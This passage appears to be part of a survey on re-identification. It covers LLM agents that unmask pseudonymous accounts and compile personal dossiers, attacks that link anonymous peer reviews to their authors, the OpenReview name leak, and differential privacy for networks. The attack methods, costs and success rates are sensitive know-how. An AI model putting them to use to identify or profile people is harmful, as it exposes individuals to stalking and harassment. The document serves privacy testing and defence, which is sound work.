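The film test is closer to the original Netflix setting. In 2024, 9,781 users of Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities by topic, posted both in its largest general film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. Lermen and colleagues treated each person's posts in the large community as one account and their posts in the smaller ones as another. An LLM reduced the posts to film titles, estimated scores and dates, and the attack used only these.

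| Films discussed in both halves | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

People who had discussed ten or more films in both places were about fifteen times as likely to be found as people with one film in common, but they were rare. Calculating from the table, they made up roughly 116 of the attack's 830 or so correct matches at 90% precision. A data holder who withheld only the most prolific reviewers would therefore leave most of the findable people in the release.

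Overall recall was low because nearly half of these users had only one film in common. The test excluded users with none. The older attack, given the same titles, scores and dates, could not match any users at 99% precision. The newer attack did better because it also read the reviews, and two reviews that praise the same scene of an obscure film are much stronger evidence of a shared author than two scores of seven out of ten.

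A second Reddit test split accounts by time, as if someone had abandoned one account and opened another. Lermen and colleagues divided each user's comments into an earlier and a later half and deleted a year of comments between them, so that the attack could not match the halves by their discussion of the same current events. Every user had been active for at least three years and had at least 100 comments in each half. The attack had to match 5,000 earlier halves against 10,000 later ones.

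The Search stage placed the right account among the top 15 for about 80% of people, so the later stages could not identify more than that. In the Calibrate stage, Lermen and colleagues had an LLM compare proposed matches two at a time and judge which was more plausible, then ranked the matches with a rating system like the one used in chess. With this ranking, the attack identified a third of all users at 99% precision. An adapted Netflix attack that used only the communities people had posted in identified almost no one, even at 90% precision.

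The tournament needs many targets to compare, so it would not help a stalker with only one. In the film test it did worse than asking the strong model for its confidence.

### Letting an agent search the web

The staged attacks need a pool of candidates. Lermen and colleagues also tried an AI agent, an LLM that can take a series of steps on its own, which searched the open web instead. The agent received a summary of an account and looked for the person behind it. Of 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, it correctly identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, a precision of 90%. The agent cost $1 to $4 per profile.

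Results on Reddit were weaker. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong guesses, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with one wrong guess. Lermen and colleagues attributed the lower recall in the career group to generic posts, since, direct identifiers aside, many of those users had written little that distinguished them from other software engineers.

The only genuinely pseudonymous people in the study were scientists whom the AI company Anthropic had interviewed about their use of AI, using an automated interviewer. Anthropic published 125 of these transcripts, partly redacted. Li had already matched 6 of 24 scientists to their published papers by searching for the projects they described. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 transcripts in which people discussed past research. It named 11 people, and a manual check judged nine to be right, while two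 conflicted with details in the transcript. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the nine, so the precision of 82% is an estimate. Redacting names does not remove the risk of identification, because a description of an unusual project can lead to the scientist's published paper.

### How common real matches are

In all the staged tests described so far, every target had an account in the pool. A real attacker usually can't count on that, and precision suffers when they are wrong. Take the LinkedIn result of 45.1% recall at 99% precision and run the attack on 1,000 people. If all of them have an account in the pool, the attacker makes 451 right guesses and about 4.6 wrong ones. Suppose wrong guesses stay equally frequent, at 4.6 per 1,000 people, however many of those people have accounts:

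| People with an account, out of 1,000 | Right guesses | Wrong guesses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 451 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 100 | 45 | 4.6 | 91% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 50% |

The same attack that was almost always right is now right half the time, although nothing about the method has changed.

The assumption about wrong guesses is probably too kind to the attacker. When someone's real account is in the pool, it often beats the lookalikes. When it is missing, the best lookalike always comes out on top. Lermen and colleagues give a formula that separates the two cases:

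precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of targets with a match, R is recall, W is the rate of wrong guesses among targets with a match, and F is the rate of guesses among targets without one. The table sets both W and F to 0.46%. Doubling F would reduce precision to 84% when one target in ten has a match and to 33% when one in a hundred does.

Lermen and colleagues measured F on the time-split Reddit data by adding 5,000 targets with no match. They report that the attack, without the tournament, could still reach at least 9% recall at 90% precision when only 1 target in 10,000 had a match. This result looks far better for the attacker than the table above, partly because they tightened the cut-off to restore 90% precision, at lower recall, while the table keeps the cut-off fixed.

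But 5,000 targets are too few to support the figure for the case where only 1 target in 10,000 has a match. In that case, a recall of 9% means 0.09 right guesses for every 10,000 targets, so 90% precision allows only 0.01 wrong ones, or one in a million targets. Even an attack that made no wrong guesses on 5,000 targets could have a true error rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, and its precision would then be below 2%. Because the error rate could be that high, 90% precision is safe to claim only if at least about 1 target in 18 has a match.

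An attacker can often do better than that by choosing whom to look for. For example, someone who has heard a colleague mention posting on a site already knows that the site contains a match.

### What the test accounts had in common

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test accounts were probably easier to identify than most. People who put a LinkedIn address in their Hacker News biography weren't trying to hide, and they may share more about themselves than people who are. Accounts split in two for testing have a different flaw. The halves are too alike because they came from one person using one site under one name, whereas someone with an official account and a secret one may write about different things in each.

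They therefore expect lower recall in practice, but argue that a cautious attacker should not make more wrong guesses about ordinary accounts than about these. This argument is reasonable for W, but precision also depends on π, which the attacker rarely knows.

The models may also have seen some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts in training. Lermen and colleagues argue that memorisation alone would not explain why more reasoning effort improved the results, and that users would be at risk even if the models had memorised their posts. They also cite contrary evidence from a 2024 study, in which even the best models struggled to re-identify people in anonymised court decisions. Their own tests used models from late 2025, so repeating them with newer models should give higher recall.

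### Building a dossier from a name

Re-identification is often only a first step, because an attacker can use the name to find more information about the person. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that searches free and paid public online sources and compiles what it finds about a person into a dossier. According to Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian news article on the study, the agent started from a name and enough information to tell the person apart from namesakes. It produced dossiers on about 140 volunteers for roughly 100 dollars each, and 89 of the volunteers read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire.

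These 89 people gave the dossiers an average accuracy of 8.2 out of 10, and their median estimate was that a human would have needed 30 hours to do the same work. The agent found evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses. It worked out one address from the family's e-mail domain, which abbreviated the street name and house number. It also inferred people's time zones from the timestamps on software they had written.

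To compare the agent with professionals, Paleka and colleagues hired three private investigators. Both sides answered 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators spent about four hours on each case and got 55% right at an average cost of 284 dollars, Antipov reports. The agent reached the same score for 16 dollars and got 78% right for 70 dollars. The investigators could use paid databases and AI tools but could not interview people or visit places, so their score understates what they can do in a normal case. The sample of seven volunteers is also small. Even so, the cost difference is so large that a fairer comparison would be unlikely to reverse it.

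The dossiers also contained mistakes. Nearly 97% of the volunteers who answered found at least one, and a detailed check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false. In one dossier, the agent mistook a family cat with a Facebook page for the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, adds that 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm. When asked about the dossiers as a whole, 27% of the volunteers rated the potential harm as high. A dossier can therefore harm someone whether or not it is accurate, and a reader who has confirmed a few true details is more likely to believe the false ones.

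The researchers also tested decoys by planting false details about one volunteer online, including a changed birth year and a paper's acknowledgements that thanked an invented girlfriend. The agent noted in its dossier that the person seemed to be deliberately obscuring the record, 爱范儿 reports. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, adding 5% to the cost of the investigation. One volunteer is weak evidence, but an agent that cross-checks its sources will probably notice most false details that contradict the rest of the record.

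### What to test before releasing ratings or text

A first test of a ratings table needs only counting, not an LLM. For each user, the tester takes the two or three items that the fewest people rated and counts how many other users rated all of them. If the count is zero for most users, an attacker who learns those items can find most users' records. Repeating the count with items chosen at random from each user's ratings shows the risk from an attacker who happens to know only some of what a person rated.

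For reviews and posts, the data holder can split its own accounts by date, leave a gap between the halves, and run the four stages on them with the strongest models available. It should report results by how much each person wrote, because an average identification rate of 8.5% can include a group with a rate of 48%. The test should also include many people with no match, to measure how often the attack names a match for them anyway. Showing that this happens less than once in 10,000 tries takes about 30,000 such people, even if the attack makes no mistakes in the test.

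Data holders know who their users are more often than outside researchers do. They can draw a random sample of accounts with registered names, let an agent search the web for the owners, and check its guesses against the register. This avoids relying on people who publicly linked their own accounts. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, testing 1,000 accounts would cost 1,000 to 4,000 dollars. Asking the sampled users for consent would make the sample less random, but the test produces a list of real names matched to private posts, so the tester has to guard that list more carefully than the original data and delete it after scoring.

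Testers also need to search for names that people typed themselves, because software that removes personal details misses some. Two recent tests of search data show how much the method of counting matters. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors, and the European Commission has proposed measures for anonymising it. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) describes a large test in which the share of people re-identified stayed below a cautious threshold, and an attacker could not easily have confirmed which matches were right. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) describes a test that looked for revealing queries instead, and found several people in Spain who had typed their full names in queries about their own numerology. Each name was rare enough to lead to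 a single person in public sources, and the location attached to the query matched that person's province.

Both results can be true, because a few people can be very easy to find even when the average rate is low. For the EDPB, one reliable identification is enough to show that the data are not anonymous, so a test that reports only the average can miss the decisive cases. A tester should therefore also search deliberately for the most revealing records, starting with those that contain a full name, a rare illness or an unusual job.

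## Testing whether peer review and citation records keep people anonymous

Academic journals and conferences promise anonymity to reviewers, and often to authors. In single-blind review, authors don't know who reviewed their paper. In double-blind review, authors also leave their names and affiliations out of the submission, mainly to stop reviewers from favouring big names. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun et al., 2017) cites an experiment at a web-search conference in which reviewers who could see the authors were 1.76 times more likely to recommend accepting papers by famous ones.

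### What a submission gives away

An anonymous submission can still reveal who wrote it through its topic, writing style, references and any accompanying code or data. At ASE 2016, a software-engineering conference, Le Goues and colleagues asked reviewers who thought they knew an author why they thought so. The most common answer was the paper's topic (75 responses), followed by an obvious pointer to earlier work, a dataset or source code (31). Another 21 had already reviewed the paper or read a draft. Some reviewers found the project's website or public code while searching for related work, which careful editing of the manuscript can't prevent.

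Many authors also post a named copy of their paper online before the reviews are finished. Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) studied about 5,000 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Papers by well-known authors had a higher acceptance rate if a copy was on the preprint server arXiv before or during review. Papers by the least-known authors had a lower acceptance rate if they were posted this early. This is only a correlation, and authors may post their more polished papers early.

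A paper's reference list can often identify its author. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on papers by 2,070 prolific arXiv authors, most of whom had around 100 papers each. They counted how often each frequently cited surname appeared in a paper's references, and a small network learned to match these counts to authors. Using references alone, it identified the correct author for 54.3% of unseen papers. Accuracy fell to 43.3% when self-citations were excluded, so banning them would reduce accuracy by only about a fifth. Adding the full text to the complete reference list raised accuracy to 73.4%.

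The number of earlier papers per author affected accuracy more than the number of candidate authors. With 25 papers per author, accuracy fell to 57.0%, but it barely moved, to 56.4%, when the pool grew from 2,070 to 5,292 authors. These results somewhat overstate what an attacker could do. Bauersfeld and colleagues split each author's papers at random, so the network could learn from papers written after the one it had to identify, while a reviewer has only the earlier ones. The method also always picks an author from its pool, and most submissions have authors with far fewer papers.

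### Guessing from a title and an abstract

Language models don't need special training on each author, because their training data already includes much of the literature. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave two open models only a paper's title and abstract and asked them to pick its last author from five names. The models' training data ended in 2023 and the papers were from 2024 and 2025, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Twenty graduate researchers did the same task on five machine-learning papers each.

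| Who ranked the five names | Where the four wrong names came from | True author ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 researchers | Same research topic | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same research topic, via Semantic Scholar | 42.3% |
| Llama 3-70B | Same research topic, via Semantic Scholar | 40.4% |
| Llama 3-70B | Same research topic, via OpenAlex | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Random researchers, any field | 68.5% |

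Gloire and Mitra describe the model's 42% as a nearly fourfold improvement on the researchers' 11%. But picking one of five names at random gives 20%, and the researchers were below chance at every rank. They put the true author last in 39 of 100 cases, where random guessing would do so in about 20. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain this. Many participants may have seen the same few misleading papers, or the scoring may have resolved ties against the true author. In either case, the 11% is not a usable measure of what people can do, and the model's result should be compared with chance, which it roughly doubled.

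Accuracy depends heavily on which wrong names are included among the candidates. Much of the 68.5% comes from ruling out people in unrelated fields, such as a biologist for a paper on machine translation. When every candidate works on the same topic, about 40% is realistic, and Llama 3-70B scored slightly lower still when the names came from OpenAlex, which supplied more closely matched candidates. A reviewer listing possible authors would probably choose closely matched candidates too.

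The model could also return a shortlist, adding names until its confidence in them passed 50%. The list averaged about two names and contained the true author for about 58% of computer-science papers and 66% of medical ones, compared with 40% for two names drawn at random. The model did about as well when the target was the paper's least-published author as when it was the most-published one, so the last author's fame wasn't the main clue.

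The test is only limited evidence about real reviewing. The true author was always on the list, and when Gloire and Mitra let models name authors freely, the answers were too inconsistent to analyse. However, the models were also old and worked offline. An agent that can search the web, like the one Lermen and colleagues used on pseudonymous accounts, could find the preprint and read the names off it.

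### How often reviewers guess, and how often they are wrong

In practice, reviewers can choose whether to guess who wrote a paper, and they usually don't. Le Goues and colleagues collected these guesses alongside 2,819 reviews at the 2016 editions of ASE and two programming-language conferences, OOPSLA and PLDI.

| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a correct guess | 9.8% | 25.6% | 19.1% |
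| Guessing reviews that named no author correctly | 27.9% | 14.7% | 25.9% |
| Papers for which at least one reviewer guessed correctly | 24.6% | 50.0% | 44.1% |

In the terms used for attacks on networks, the reviewers had low recall and fairly high precision. The last row matters most to authors, because each paper has at least three reviewers and one who knows the author can sway the others. Self-described experts guessed more often than other reviewers but were generally no more accurate. Several times, programme committee members said they had been sure a colleague wrote a paper but had been wrong.

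Even a wrong guess may affect a paper's chances. PLDI accepted 6.8% of the papers for which no reviewer guessed an author, 22.3% of those with a correct guess and 25.0% of those with only wrong guesses. One explanation is that reviewers who like a paper assume that somebody they respect wrote it. At ASE, guessing made no difference to acceptance.

The figures probably understate how much reviewers knew, since answering was optional, and the researchers had all chaired these conferences and supported double-blind review. Bharadhwaj and colleagues summarise older studies in several disciplines, which found that blinding worked 53% to 73% of the time. At PLDI, 13% of the papers attracted 40% of the guesses, so anonymising a few papers better would remove many guesses.

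### Matching a review to the reviewer's own paper

Reviewers usually have more to lose than authors if they are identified, because they may have to reject the work of people who will later judge their own. Many large conferences now require authors to review other submissions in the same round. If the venue publishes all submissions and reviews, an anonymous review appears on the same website as the reviewer's own paper.

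Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, tested whether an attacker can link a review to a paper its reviewer wrote. A match does not name the reviewer, but it narrows the candidates from everyone who might have reviewed the submission to the few people who wrote the matching paper.

Conferences don't reveal who wrote which review, so Wang and Luo built their test from F1000, a publishing platform on which reviewers sign their reports. They found people who had both reviewed a paper and written one there, then removed names, e-mail addresses and affiliations from the reviews. This gave 298 test cases from 256 reviewers. For each case, the attacker had to find the reviewer's own article among a median of 414 candidates from the same broad research area and period.

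The ECHO attack works in two stages. The first compares the review with each candidate's title and abstract and with its rebuttal, the authors' published reply to their own reviewers. It measures how similar the texts are in meaning and vocabulary, and compares the review and rebuttal for habits such as punctuation and the use of words like "however". A statistical model fitted on other reviewers weighs these measures and keeps the 20 best candidates. In the second stage, a language model compares the review with each of the 20, and the attack ranks them by combining the language model's score with the first-stage score.

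| Attack | Own paper ranked first | Own paper in top 10 | Cost for all 298 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.5% | 5.3% | – |
| ECHO with GPT-6 Luna | 34.6% | 63.4% | $2.74 |
| ECHO with Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.3% | 64.8% | $81 |
| ECHO with GPT-6 Astra | 56.4% | 66.4% | $143 |

The first stage put the right paper among the 20 in only 67.4% of cases, so the second stage could not exceed that figure, and Astra came close to it. When Wang and Luo skipped the first stage for 20 reviews and had Astra read every candidate, it ranked the right paper first for 14 and in the top ten for 19. This cost about $11 a review, while the cheap version costs less than a cent. At that rate, running the cheap version on all 76,139 reviews behind ICLR's 2026 decisions would cost about $700 in model fees.

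Having an AI rewrite reviews makes reviewers slightly harder to identify. Wang and Luo had GPT-6 Luna either correct each review's grammar and clarity or paraphrase it in neutral academic English. The attack ranked the reviewer's own paper first for 34.6% of reviewers before rewriting, 22.1% after light editing and 20.5% after full paraphrase. The right paper was still in the top ten 56.7% and 49.7% of the time, respectively, after the two kinds of rewriting. Paraphrasing removed about 60% of the information in the writing style. It removed almost none of the information in the content, because a reviewer who keeps asking about one statistical method still asks about it in the new wording. The attack had not been adjusted for rewritten text. An attacker who expected rewriting could use content alone, which ranked the right paper first for 28.9% of the original reviews.

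The results may be weaker at conferences. Conference pools run to thousands of submissions, and a whole team usually writes the rebuttal, which mixes their writing styles. F1000 also covers many disciplines, so its eight research areas are broader than the topics within a single conference, and a reviewer's speciality stands out more. The main tests kept reviewers' references to their own papers, which reviewers have no reason to avoid when they sign their reviews. Every reviewer in the test had a paper in the pool, so the results don't show how often the attack would identify the wrong team when the reviewer had submitted nothing.

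### The OpenReview leak

In November 2025, a software fault in OpenReview, a nonprofit platform that handles submissions and reviews for most of the big AI conferences, directly revealed reviewers' names. According to a reconstruction by the vendor blog atoms.dev, based partly on OpenReview's own statement, a function that lets programs search for user profiles answered requests from anyone on the internet. A caller could get the profile of whoever held a given role, such as a particular reviewer of a particular submission, and could build a list of names by repeating the request with different numbers.

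ICLR's organisers heard of the fault at 10:09 a.m. US Eastern time on 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. By then someone had copied the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers) for more than 10,000 ICLR submissions, which ICLR (2025) put at 45% of the conference's submissions. The data soon circulated online, and the next morning the organisers found that someone had posted public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers.

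ICLR reported attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that outsiders had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. In a later retrospective, ICLR said that some reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores. The fault had existed for about three weeks, since the start of the author response period, and people reportedly exploited it as early as 11 November. The organisers therefore could not tell which score changes were honest.

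The ICLR organisers froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its state before the authors' replies, and gave each paper a new area chair whose name the attackers did not have. The new chairs had to read the existing discussion and work out where it would have led. The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers but decided that this would be too much work for the reviewers and would disrupt other conferences. OpenReview banned the person who had shared the names, and ICLR rejected the papers of members who had tried to collude or harass others.

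ICLR concluded that the reset had worked, because the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years. This is reassuring for the conference as a whole, but less so for an author who had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score and then lost the increase in the reset.

Other venues fared better. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that the leak exposed the chairs of nine papers. The organisers of this reviewing service for language-technology conferences replaced those chairs and promised new reviewers for resubmitted papers whose earlier reviewers' names had leaked. ACL (2025), the association behind those conferences, threatened multi-year bans for anyone who used or shared the names.

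HotCRP, a rival to OpenReview, has had similar trouble. Kohler (2026) reported in *Security notice 202601* that an attacker had downloaded about 500 submissions to a computer-security conference from it, but no names. vuln.today's *Hotcrp* page describes a separate flaw, present since 2017, that let logged-in users work out who had written anonymous reviews and comments.

### When a hidden name protects a cheat

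Anonymity can also protect dishonest reviewers. Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*, report that OpenReview's staff found 94 reviewer profiles with false identities. The cheat signs up to review under a real researcher's name, copying that person's affiliation and publications but giving an e-mail address the cheat controls. The organisers accept the applicant, who appears qualified. The cheat then asks to review papers they wrote under their real name, sometimes tuning the false profile so that the matching software assigns them those papers, and recommends acceptance.

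E-mail verification did not stop this. All 94 profiles had an address whose holder had clicked a verification link, and 92 of the addresses belonged to reputable universities. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, and some cheats had created one that resembled a colleague's name. The count of 94 includes only the cases that staff found.

With signed reviews, the researcher whose name the cheat had used might come across a report they never wrote. In a double-blind system, neither the authors nor the public see the name, so nobody who could recognise the fraud gets the chance. But signing would expose every honest reviewer to the pressure that followed the ICLR leak, and it would catch only a small number of impostors, after their reviews had already influenced the decision.

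The organisers failed to check who the reviewers were, and they can fix that without revealing reviewers' identities to anyone else. Shah and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to log in with the account they used to publish their earlier papers, having established researchers vouch for newcomers, and looking harder at profiles created just before a deadline. Some conferences already assign papers partly at random, which makes it harder for a dishonest reviewer to get the paper they want. Stricter checks can make the next leak more damaging, because the platform holds better proof of who its reviewers are.

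### What a venue can decide

*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review But Are Concerned About Resubmission Bias* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) describes the three policies in common use, all of which hide reviewers' names from authors and the public.

| Policy | Reviews | Rejected papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Never public | Never public | ICML until 2025 |
| Partially open | Public after decisions, for accepted papers | Public only if the authors agree | NeurIPS |
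| Fully open | Public after the review deadline, for all papers | Public from submission | ICLR |

Rao and colleagues surveyed 2,385 people, most of them researchers who had both written and reviewed machine-learning papers. A third of reviewers feared being identified when a conference released reviews. The survey closed in early September 2025, before the leak, so the share may well be higher now. Even so, 89% wanted at least some reviews made public, and 48% said they felt more incentive to write a good review if it might be published.

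Only 27% of respondents supported releasing rejected papers, and withholding them also protects anonymity more than withholding rebuttals does. ICLR rejected 8,408 of the 13,763 papers it decided on in 2026. If those had stayed private, an attacker could not have linked a review to a rejected paper, though the attack would still have pointed to some other team. The main argument for releasing them is deterrence, since 72% of respondents thought it would discourage people from submitting careless AI-written papers. Even without rebuttals, when it had only titles and abstracts to compare, ECHO put the right paper in the top ten 54.7% of the time.

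The risks of releasing reviews depend on when they are released. If reviews appear only after the decisions, nobody can use them to identify a reviewer and press for a higher score, but an author with a grudge could still use them to identify the reviewer a year later. Venues also choose when to show reviewers the authors' names. ASE did so as soon as a reviewer had submitted a first review, which in a couple of cases helped the committee understand a paper's contribution. PLDI revealed authors' names only for accepted papers, so that rejected papers could go to another conference still anonymous.

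Clear instructions and checks at submission catch obvious failures of author anonymity, such as a link to a named code repository. PLDI let authors send code to the chair, who passed it to reviewers on request. Chairs can also ask reviewers to guess the authors before revealing them, as these three conferences did, and compare the results from year to year.

A venue should test every function of its platform, first without logging in and then as an ordinary author, and check whether any response contains a hidden name. That test would have caught the OpenReview fault. Limiting how many profiles one caller can look up would at least have slowed the copying of 10,000 records.

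A venue also knows who wrote each of its reviews, whereas Wang and Luo had to rely on signed reviews for that information. Before publishing its reviews, the venue can run the matching attack on them, using machines it controls, and count how often the reviewer's own paper ranks near the top. It should include reviewers who submitted nothing, to measure how often the attack identifies the wrong person. If the attack succeeds too often, the venue can publish the area chair's summary instead of the reviews.

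## Protecting a network before it is released

A data holder whose tests show that people are identifiable can remove names, alter links until people look alike, add calibrated noise, release a synthetic network, release only statistics, or release nothing. Across this list, protection roughly increases and usefulness to the recipient decreases. However, a badly made synthetic network can reveal more about people than a carefully altered real one.

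### Removing names

Replacing names with codes preserves every link, so the network stays almost as useful for analysis. It protects people from a reader who knows nothing else about them, but not from someone who holds a second network with some of the same members, as the matching attack on Flickr and Twitter showed, or from a colleague who knows how many contacts they have.

### Altering links until people look alike

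The holder can also change the network until it is k-anonymous on some feature. When that feature is degree, this is called k-degree anonymity. Suppose Ana is friends with Ben, Carla and Dana, and Ben and Carla are friends with each other. The degrees are 3, 2, 2 and 1, so Ana and Dana each have a unique degree. If the holder deletes the link between Ana and Ben, Ana and Carla have two friends each and Ben and Dana have one each, which meets the condition for k = 2. But the deletion also removes the network's only triangle, so anyone studying how often two friends of the same person know each other would get a wrong answer. Adding a link between Ben and Dana instead would also work, but the released network would then contain a false friendship.

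De Jong, van der Loo and Takes (2024), in *The anonymization problem in social networks*, compared deleting links, adding links and rewiring, in which two pairs of friends swap partners. On artificial networks of 500 people, random deletion generally worked best, while adding and rewiring sometimes left more people unique than before. People with fewer neighbours have fewer possible neighbourhood shapes, so they are more likely to match someone else.

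On real networks, they deleted up to 5% of the links, favouring those whose removal affected the most people who were unique in the network. On average, this made 4.8 times as many people anonymous as random deletion did. In a network of scientific co-authors, random deletion at first left fewer people anonymous, because it broke up groups whose members looked alike. Making everyone anonymous did far more damage to the networks. Clustering, the 100 most central people and most of the other properties they measured changed by more than 5% in nearly every network, and some e-mail and Facebook networks kept only a small fraction of their links.

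Altering a network for a chosen feature, such as degree, protects people against an attacker who relies on that feature. Someone who knows the degrees of a person's friends can still identify people in a network altered only for degree, and stricter features require more deletions. Light alteration doesn't stop the matching attack, which still worked with far more links missing.

### Adding calibrated noise

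With altered links, the holder has to guess what an attacker knows. Differential privacy avoids the guess by limiting how much any one record can affect what the holder publishes. A procedure A, which must involve chance, is ε-differentially private if

Pr[A(X) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(X′) ∈ Y]

for every pair of datasets X and X′ that differ in one record, and for every set Y of possible results. In words, adding or removing one record can make any result at most e^ε times more likely or less likely. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget protects more. The table shows how sure an attacker can become that a certain link exists, starting from 50% or from 1%, if no other link gives it away.

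| ε | e^ε | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 9 | 8,100 | 99.99% | 99% |
| 20 | 485 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Privacy budgets add up across releases from the same network. Twelve releases at ε = 1 use a total of 12, so the data holder needs to keep a running count.

The noise a result needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one record can change the true answer. For a count, the usual method adds a random number from a Laplace distribution with a sharp peak at zero and a standard deviation of √2 × sensitivity ÷ ε.

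The holder of a network must also decide whether one record is a single link (edge-level privacy) or a person with all their links (node-level privacy). Edge-level privacy protects less than many people assume. Hehir, Niu and Slavković (2025), in *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy*, point out that it leaves attributes such as age or diagnosis unprotected, and that many versions treat the list of members as public. In a network of people in addiction treatment, membership may be the most sensitive fact.

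Edge-level protection also weakens for well-connected people. If two networks differ in k links, the limit on the ratio of their output probabilities becomes e^(kε). At ε = 1, the limit for all of a person's links together is e^5, or about 148, for someone with five links, and e^100, a number with 44 digits, for someone with 100. The second limit is too large to give any practical protection. An attacker may still struggle to confirm any one of that person's friendships, but could easily learn that the person has many.

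Take a network of 10,000 people with 150,000 links, or 30 per person, and suppose the holder publishes only the number of links at ε = 1:

| What the noise hides | Sensitivity | Standard deviation of the noise | Share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 1 | 1.4 | 0.001% |
| One person, with any number of links | 9,999 | 14,100 | 9% |
| One person, if nobody has more than 100 links | 100 | 141 | 0.09% |

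Edge-level privacy adds negligible noise to a count of links. Node-level privacy adds far more because it has to allow for a person who is linked to everybody else, even if no such person exists. Limiting each person to 100 links makes the count useful again, with a noise standard deviation of 141 at an ε of 1. Edge-level privacy needs the same amount of noise to cover all 100 of a person's links at a total ε of 1, because ε must then be 0.01 per link.

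The limit on links per person must hold for everyone in the data. If one person has 340 links, noise calibrated to a limit of 100 doesn't hide that person. Using the highest degree in the data as the limit isn't safe either, because that number may belong to a single person. Hod, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Modeling of Disease Transmission within Human Contact Networks*, suggest choosing the limit from knowledge of similar data or using a small part of the privacy budget to set it. The data holder then deletes links until everyone is within the limit.

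But one person can strongly affect which links the holder deletes, so the deletion step has a sensitivity of its own. Suppose the rule drops everyone with more than 100 links, and 1,000 people have exactly 100. A newcomer who links to all of them pushes each to 101, and the rule drops all 1,000. If no two of them were linked to each other, that removes 100,000 of the 150,000 links, so noise calibrated to 100 could not hide the newcomer's arrival.

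A more stable rule starts with an empty network and puts the real links back in a fixed order, skipping any that would take either person past 100 links. A newcomer gains at most 100 links. Each may block a later link of the same neighbour, and that may let in another link, but each such chain changes the total number of links by at most one, so the total changes by at most 100. Hod and colleagues chose a published pruning algorithm because it is stable in this sense.

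Noise is much more damaging if the holder wants to publish the network itself. The simplest edge-level method switches each pair of people between linked and unlinked with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1. In the example network, which has almost 50 million pairs, this would keep about 110,000 of the real links and add 13.4 million false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred published links would be real. More refined methods keep the number of links roughly right, but they can't publish most of the true links without revealing them.

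### Releasing a synthetic network

A synthetic network is an invented network that resembles the real one in chosen respects. To make theirs, Hod and colleagues computed statistics such as the number of links within and between age groups, with node-level noise. They then fitted a statistical model to the noisy statistics and used it to generate new networks. Because the model was fitted only to the noisy statistics, the original guarantee covers every network it generates, however many there are.

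They tested this by simulating the spread of an infection like gonorrhoea among 10,000 men who have sex with men, in a network simulated from survey data. The noise generally added little bias, even within separate age and racial groups. In one typical setting, with ε = 1 and a cap of three links, the noise caused 26% of the variation in the simulated infection rate. The random choice of synthetic network caused 48%, and chance in the simulated outbreak the rest. A model that recorded only how age groups mixed did worse even without noise, because it missed other patterns such as people having several partners at once.

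These conditions were favourable because nobody in the network had more than three partners, so the cap could be very low, and because the "real" network came from the same kind of model that the researchers then fitted. A social network in which some members have many connections would need a much higher cap and more noise. A synthetic network is reliable only for the patterns somebody measured.

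Other methods aim to preserve more of the network under the weaker edge-level protection. *Polynomial-Time Differentially Private Synthetic Graph Release with Nearly-Linear Additive Error* (Eliáš, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) approximately preserves the number of links between every possible group of people and everyone else. The error is negligible for a group with very many outside links, but it can exceed the number of links a single person has. People who don't trust the data holder can add noise to their own contact lists before handing them over. *LDPGraph* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists to estimate how many triangles each person belongs to, builds the triangles, then adds links until the degrees fit. Because the noise from every person adds up, the result is less accurate than when one central holder adds the noise.

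### Releasing only statistics, or nothing

Noisy statistics have the same privacy guarantee as a synthetic network made from them. They are still the safer release, because publishing a few figures uses less of the privacy budget and nobody can mistake invented details for real ones. However, recipients can only answer the questions that the holder anticipated. Without the noise, someone could subtract one exact figure from another to work out a person's data, as happened with the sixth engineer's salary.

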